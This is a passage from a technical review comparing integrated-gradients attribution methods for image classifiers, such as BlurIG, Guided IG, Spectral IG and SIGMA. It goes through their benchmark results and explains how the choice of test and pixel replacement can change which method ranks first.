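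| BlurIG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.293 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, noise baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.344 |

XRAI divides a photo into segments without using the network, then ranks the segments by the attributions inside them. Here it used the attributions of integrated gradients (IG) with black and white baselines. Grouping those attributions into segments raised the AUC on ImageNet by 0.107, while the blur path scored only 0.009 higher than the same version of IG. Scores on this benchmark therefore depend much more on filling in the object than on using a better path.

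Xu and colleagues explain that XRAI trades some faithfulness to the network for maps that look coherent on everyday photos. They expect the coarse maps of XRAI and Grad-CAM to do worse on retinal images, where the important features are not natural objects. They add that XRAI could also group BlurIG's attributions.

This doesn't explain why BlurIG's F1 on retinas was lower than that of all three versions of IG. AUC and F1 can disagree when the marked region is small. Suppose lesions cover 1% of a photo and a map ranks them above 90% of the remaining pixels. The AUC is then 0.9, but the pixels ranked above the lesions cover almost ten times the lesions' area, so F1 is low. IG with noise had the highest F1, despite the stray spots in Xu and colleagues' retinal example. BlurIG's lead in AUC was only 0.003, very little for 141 photos.

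### Guided IG and the edge detector

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a path that adapts to the network. Guided IG starts from a baseline such as a black image. At each step, it moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest gradients toward their values in the photo. This is meant to avoid places where irrelevant pixels have large gradients, which leave noise in the map. Users can also set anchor points where the path must return to IG's straight line.

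Guided IG satisfies neither version of causality. Partway along the path to an image of a plain white wall, some pixels are already white while others are still black, so the intermediate image contains extrema that the original lacks. With a black baseline, the path also darkens minima, as IG's path does.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with three networks, on 5,000 photos from the Open Images collection with a ResNet, and on 165 retinal photos with an Inception-v4. BlurIG started at σ = 35, and the other path methods used a black baseline. The table gives the AUC for marked regions.

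| Method | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet | Open Images | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| BlurIG | 0.652 | 0.662 | 0.663 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The edge detector is the most informative row. It scores each pixel by how much it differs from its eight neighbours and never runs the network, so it can't explain anything about a classification. It still came within 0.06 of BlurIG on everyday photos and within 0.013 on Open Images, where it beat IG. Objects tend to contain more edges than their backgrounds, so any method that emphasises edges gains on this benchmark. The retinal photos separate the methods better, because an edge detector also responds to healthy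 blood vessels.

Noise baselines again did better on ImageNet than the axioms would suggest. With the Inception network, averaging IG over two noise images gave an AUC of 0.689, compared with 0.662 for BlurIG. BlurIG was ahead by 0.019 on Open Images and by 0.039 on retinal images.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also used the softmax information curve (SIC), a variant of the insertion test that plots the probability of the label against the amount of information revealed. BlurIG scored 0.411, 0.501 and 0.560 on the three ImageNet networks, slightly above IG's 0.402, 0.499 and 0.544. On Open Images it scored 0.659, below IG's 0.694. Guided IG with 40 anchors beat both in all four cases.

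### Ten networks and a different way to divide the credit

*Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) re-examined several variants of IG on ten ImageNet networks, using 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified photos for each. On the insertion test, BlurIG beat IG on four networks: MobileNetV2 (0.202 against 0.038), ResNet50V2 (0.241 against 0.062), ResNet101V2 (0.430 against 0.184) and VGG19 (0.256 against 0.058). It lost on the other six (three DenseNets, InceptionV3, ResNet152V2 and VGG16), where it scored between 0.039 and 0.140.

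BlurIG beat IG on nine of the ten networks on the accuracy information curve (AIC), which records how often the network is right as image information is restored. On DenseNet121, for example, BlurIG scored lower than IG on the insertion test (0.080 against 0.127) but higher on AIC (0.200 against 0.134). Both tests used the same maps, but the order reversed because insertion counts the restored pixels, whereas AIC counts the information they add.

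Some of the results are hard to attribute to blur. BlurIG's insertion score was 0.430 on ResNet101V2 and 0.140 on ResNet152V2, a deeper network of the same design. It was 0.256 on VGG19 and 0.039 on VGG16. Differences in software or settings may explain part of these gaps.

The number of steps also affects the scores. Singhi and Kumari observed that the images on the blur path hardly change until about the last tenth of the steps, while IG's images brighten evenly. BlurIG therefore has far fewer useful images than IG for the same number of steps. On InceptionV3, going from 32 to 128 steps raised BlurIG's AIC from 0.250 to 0.277, while IG's rose only from 0.188 to 0.195.

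Their main subject was IDGI, a rule that Ruo Yang, Binghui Wang and Mustafa Bilgic published in 2023. IDGI keeps the path and changes how each step divides the credit. If the score changes by d during a step and pixel i has gradient gᵢ, that pixel receives

d · gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ².

Under this rule, how much the pixel itself changes no longer matters. Applying the rule to the blur path raised the insertion score on seven of the ten networks. On DenseNet121, the score rose from 0.080 to 0.281, although the images on the path were the same. A low score for BlurIG is weak evidence against the images on its path, because the scale-space axioms determine only those images and not the rule for dividing credit.

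### Spectral IG and the effect of the baseline

Spectral IG, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, adds the photo's components to a black baseline from the largest to the smallest. Each component is the product of one pattern along the rows and one along the columns. Shuffling the rows of a photo just shuffles the rows of its components, so the decomposition ignores which pixels are neighbours. Local extrema depend entirely on neighbours, and the path doesn't satisfy the scale-space axioms that restrict them.

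Spectral IG violates non-enhancement, as a four-pixel example shows. Let the top row be (1, 1) and the bottom row (1, 0), so three pixels are white and one is black. With Kim and colleagues' usual settings, the image two fifths of the way along the path has the rows (1.16, 0.74) and (0.74, 0.41). The top left pixel is a local maximum in the original, because no neighbour is brighter, yet its value rises from 1 to 1.16. Images on the path can therefore contain pixels brighter than any in the photo.

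It still did slightly better than BlurIG on most of Kim and colleagues' tests. Their main measure, DiffID, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Network | IG | BlurIG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.347 | 0.378 |
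| Pet breeds | ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.546 | 0.521 |
| Pet breeds | VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| Pet breeds | InceptionV3 | 0.344 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Flowers | ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.253 |
| Flowers | VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.322 |
| Flowers | InceptionV3 | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.282 |

BlurIG clearly beat IG on ImageNet and pets, but the two methods differ in both path and baseline. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues helps to separate these differences. They ran IG with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photos and ResNet18. DiffID was 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photo, compared with 0.312 for BlurIG on the same network. Changing the baseline to a blurred copy therefore gave IG almost all of BlurIG's advantage over IG with a black baseline, even though IG's straight path can both create and enhance extrema.

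Of the benchmark results, this one bears most directly on the axioms. It suggests that starting from a blurred image helps a great deal and that blurring step by step adds little. But it comes from one network, and the comparison would be cleaner if both methods had used the same photos and amount of blur.

Kim and colleagues also replaced their components with a Laplacian pyramid, which rebuilds a photo from the differences between successive blurred versions. This path also runs from coarse to fine, but starts from black. It averaged a DiffID of 0.351 over the nine cases, compared with 0.405 for the original components. BlurIG's average in the table is 0.390.

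Other tests gave a similar order. ROAD is a deletion test that fills in the deleted pixels so that the shape of the deleted area reveals as little as possible. On the three ImageNet networks, BlurIG scored 0.252, 0.277 and 0.303, IG scored 0.151, 0.207 and 0.213, and Spectral IG scored 0.267, 0.301 and 0.310. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-ranked pixel lies inside the marked object. It did in 66%, 66% and 63% of the photos for BlurIG, and in 56%, 63% and 56% for IG. When Kim and colleagues instead measured the overlap between maps and boxes, BlurIG and IG differed by at most 0.006.

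BlurIG did worse than IG in all four tests on text. On IMDb film reviews, for example, BlurIG scored 0.168 and IG scored 0.228 with the language model BERT-base. Words have no equivalent of a slightly blurred edge, so these results are weak evidence about how the methods compare on images.

Kim and colleagues criticise BlurIG's maps for "boundary artifacts", meaning that the attributions gather along an object's outline. This happens because blurring changes pixels near strong edges most. The outlines exist in the photo, so they are not artifacts in the sense used in the scale-space debate.

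### Paths that add noise on purpose

SIGMA, a 2026 method, goes much further in violating the axioms. Henry, Ruget and colleagues describe it in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*. It starts from the photo and needs no baseline. At each step it compares the network's scores for the image with a random pattern added and with the same pattern subtracted, to estimate a change that lowers the network's confidence. It applies that change and repeats until the confidence falls below 1%. The map divides each fall in confidence among the pixels in proportion to their gradients.

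The last image is still recognisable to a person. In one example, the classifier ended up labelling a noisy image of a goldfish "tiger shark" on some paths and "hammerhead" on others. This is a clear failure by Xu and colleagues' standard.

Henry and colleagues compared SIGMA with IG but did not test BlurIG. On 1,000 ImageNet photos, SIGMA's SIC score was 0.60 for ResNet50, 0.60 for InceptionV3 and 0.56 for MobileNetV2, while IG scored 0.53, 0.56 and 0.55. On a vision transformer, IG scored 0.76 and SIGMA 0.75. Comparisons with marked regions gave conflicting results. In X-rays of luggage, SIGMA's highest-ranked pixel lay on the forbidden object in 58% of cases, against 23% for IG. In lung scans, it lay on the nodule in 58% of cases, against 94% for IG.

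*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) describes a method that uses equally broken-up images. MMBS switches random groups of pixels from the baseline to the photo, one group after another, so the images in between mix scattered fragments of the photo with baseline pixels. In the paper's benchmark, MMBS had the best deletion score on all three networks. This may partly reflect a match between the method and the test, because deletion tests also show the network images that mix pixels from the photo with replacement pixels.

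Either features added along the path do little harm to a map, or these benchmarks rarely detect the harm, and we can't tell which from the scores.

### How the replacement changes the ranking

Deletion tests must replace the deleted pixels with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which method ranks first. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photos, using a ResNet-50. The ranking under deletion changed when they changed the replacement.

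This can happen even with a linear score. Take F = 3z₁ + z₂ and the input (0.2, 0.9). Turning pixel 1 black lowers the score by 0.6, and turning pixel 2 black lowers it by 0.9, so a map should rank pixel 2 first. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the score changes on average by 1.5 for pixel 1 and 0.5 for pixel 2. Now pixel 1 matters more. IG with a black baseline gives the order that suits black replacements, while the plain gradient gives the order that suits noise. (Picard and colleagues' proof for noise has the sign reversed, because this noise raises the score of a pixel with positive weight, but the ranking still depends on the replacement.)

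Insertion rankings were more stable on the ResNet-50, but this was because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was far out-of-distribution. Picard and colleagues measured how far by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so the method that most quickly restores something resembling the training images scores best. In deletion tests, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly close to the training data.

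Subtracting one score from the other does not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues say that this difference, called DiffID, cancels the bias from altered images. But Picard and colleagues tested it under another name, with 12 methods and ten replacements, and the rankings still changed with the replacement.

They then looked for a replacement that removes information and still gives realistic images. They measured removal by how far the network's raw scores fell. None of the 11 common replacements did both well. They instead optimised an image so that the network's last internal layer is close to zero. This gave a better compromise, but every network needs a different image.

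The 11 replacements did not include Gaussian blur, and the methods did not include BlurIG. The replacement closest to blur shuffled pixels within a small area, which keeps the coarse structure but adds sharp edges. Mild blur would probably count as realistic but poor at removing information, because a classifier could still identify many of Agarwal and Nguyen's bird images after blurring.

The omission matters because blur is common in these tests; the original version of SIC, for example, starts from a blurred photo. Blurred replacements favoured Sturmfels and colleagues' blurred baseline, and they could favour BlurIG in the same way. BlurIG and the methods closest to it often differ by only a few hundredths, so a different replacement might reverse their order.

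Retraining the network avoids some of these difficulties. In a test called ROAR, researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a dataset and train a new network on the altered images, so it is used to seeing images with missing pixels. Kim and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photos. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by Spectral IG lowered accuracy the most, to about 30% with half the pixels removed. But the new network may rely on different features from the original network, whose decisions the maps explain.

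### A test that isolates artifacts

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested IG and Guided IG without marked regions or deleted pixels. They built closed paths from a photo through two random points and back to the photo. Each path has a reverse with opposite attributions, so the average over all closed paths is zero for every pixel, and they treated zero as the correct answer. Over 10,000 of these paths, the mean squared error of Guided IG was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than that of IG, depending on the network.

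This test did not include BlurIG, because its path can't connect two arbitrary images. The test measures how much attributions depend on the route, whatever the cause, so a method that always returned zero would get a perfect result.

Another possible test is to train a network to rely on a misleading feature, such as a watermark, and check whether the map highlights it. Schut and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Blair Bilodeau and others that methods satisfying linearity and completeness can do no better than guessing at detecting reliance on spurious features. BlurIG satisfies both axioms, so a failure on this test might have nothing to do with its path.

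A more specific test would add a detector to the network. Let F be the original score and h a detector for some feature that is in neither the photo nor the baseline, so that F and F + h are equal at both ends of the path. For any fixed path, the map for F + h minus the map for F is the map for h, by linearity. By completeness, the attributions in this map add up to zero. If the path never produces the feature, they are all zero. If it does, some pixels can receive positive credit and others negative, and the sum of the absolute values measures the artifact.

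The white dumbbell on a black floor would be a good first case, with a detector for two discs separated by a darker gap. The gap is absent from both the sharp photo and a heavily blurred copy but appears at the levels in between, so BlurIG's map could contain an artifact. Fading to black never produces the gap, so IG's map would be blank. A photo of a plain wall with a detector for small specks would give the opposite result if IG's baseline were noise, because the specks would affect IG's map but would not appear in any of BlurIG's blurred copies. Since the noise baseline itself contains specks, IG's attributions need not add up to zero, but all of them would still come from specks that are not in the photo.

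Comparing BlurIG with integration along a straight path between the same two images would measure the effect of the axioms, provided both use enough steps for their sums to converge. The two methods then have the same total attribution and differ only in the intermediate images. Repeating the comparison on ordinary photographs, with detectors for features that blurring is likely to create, would show how often such artifacts occur and how large they are.
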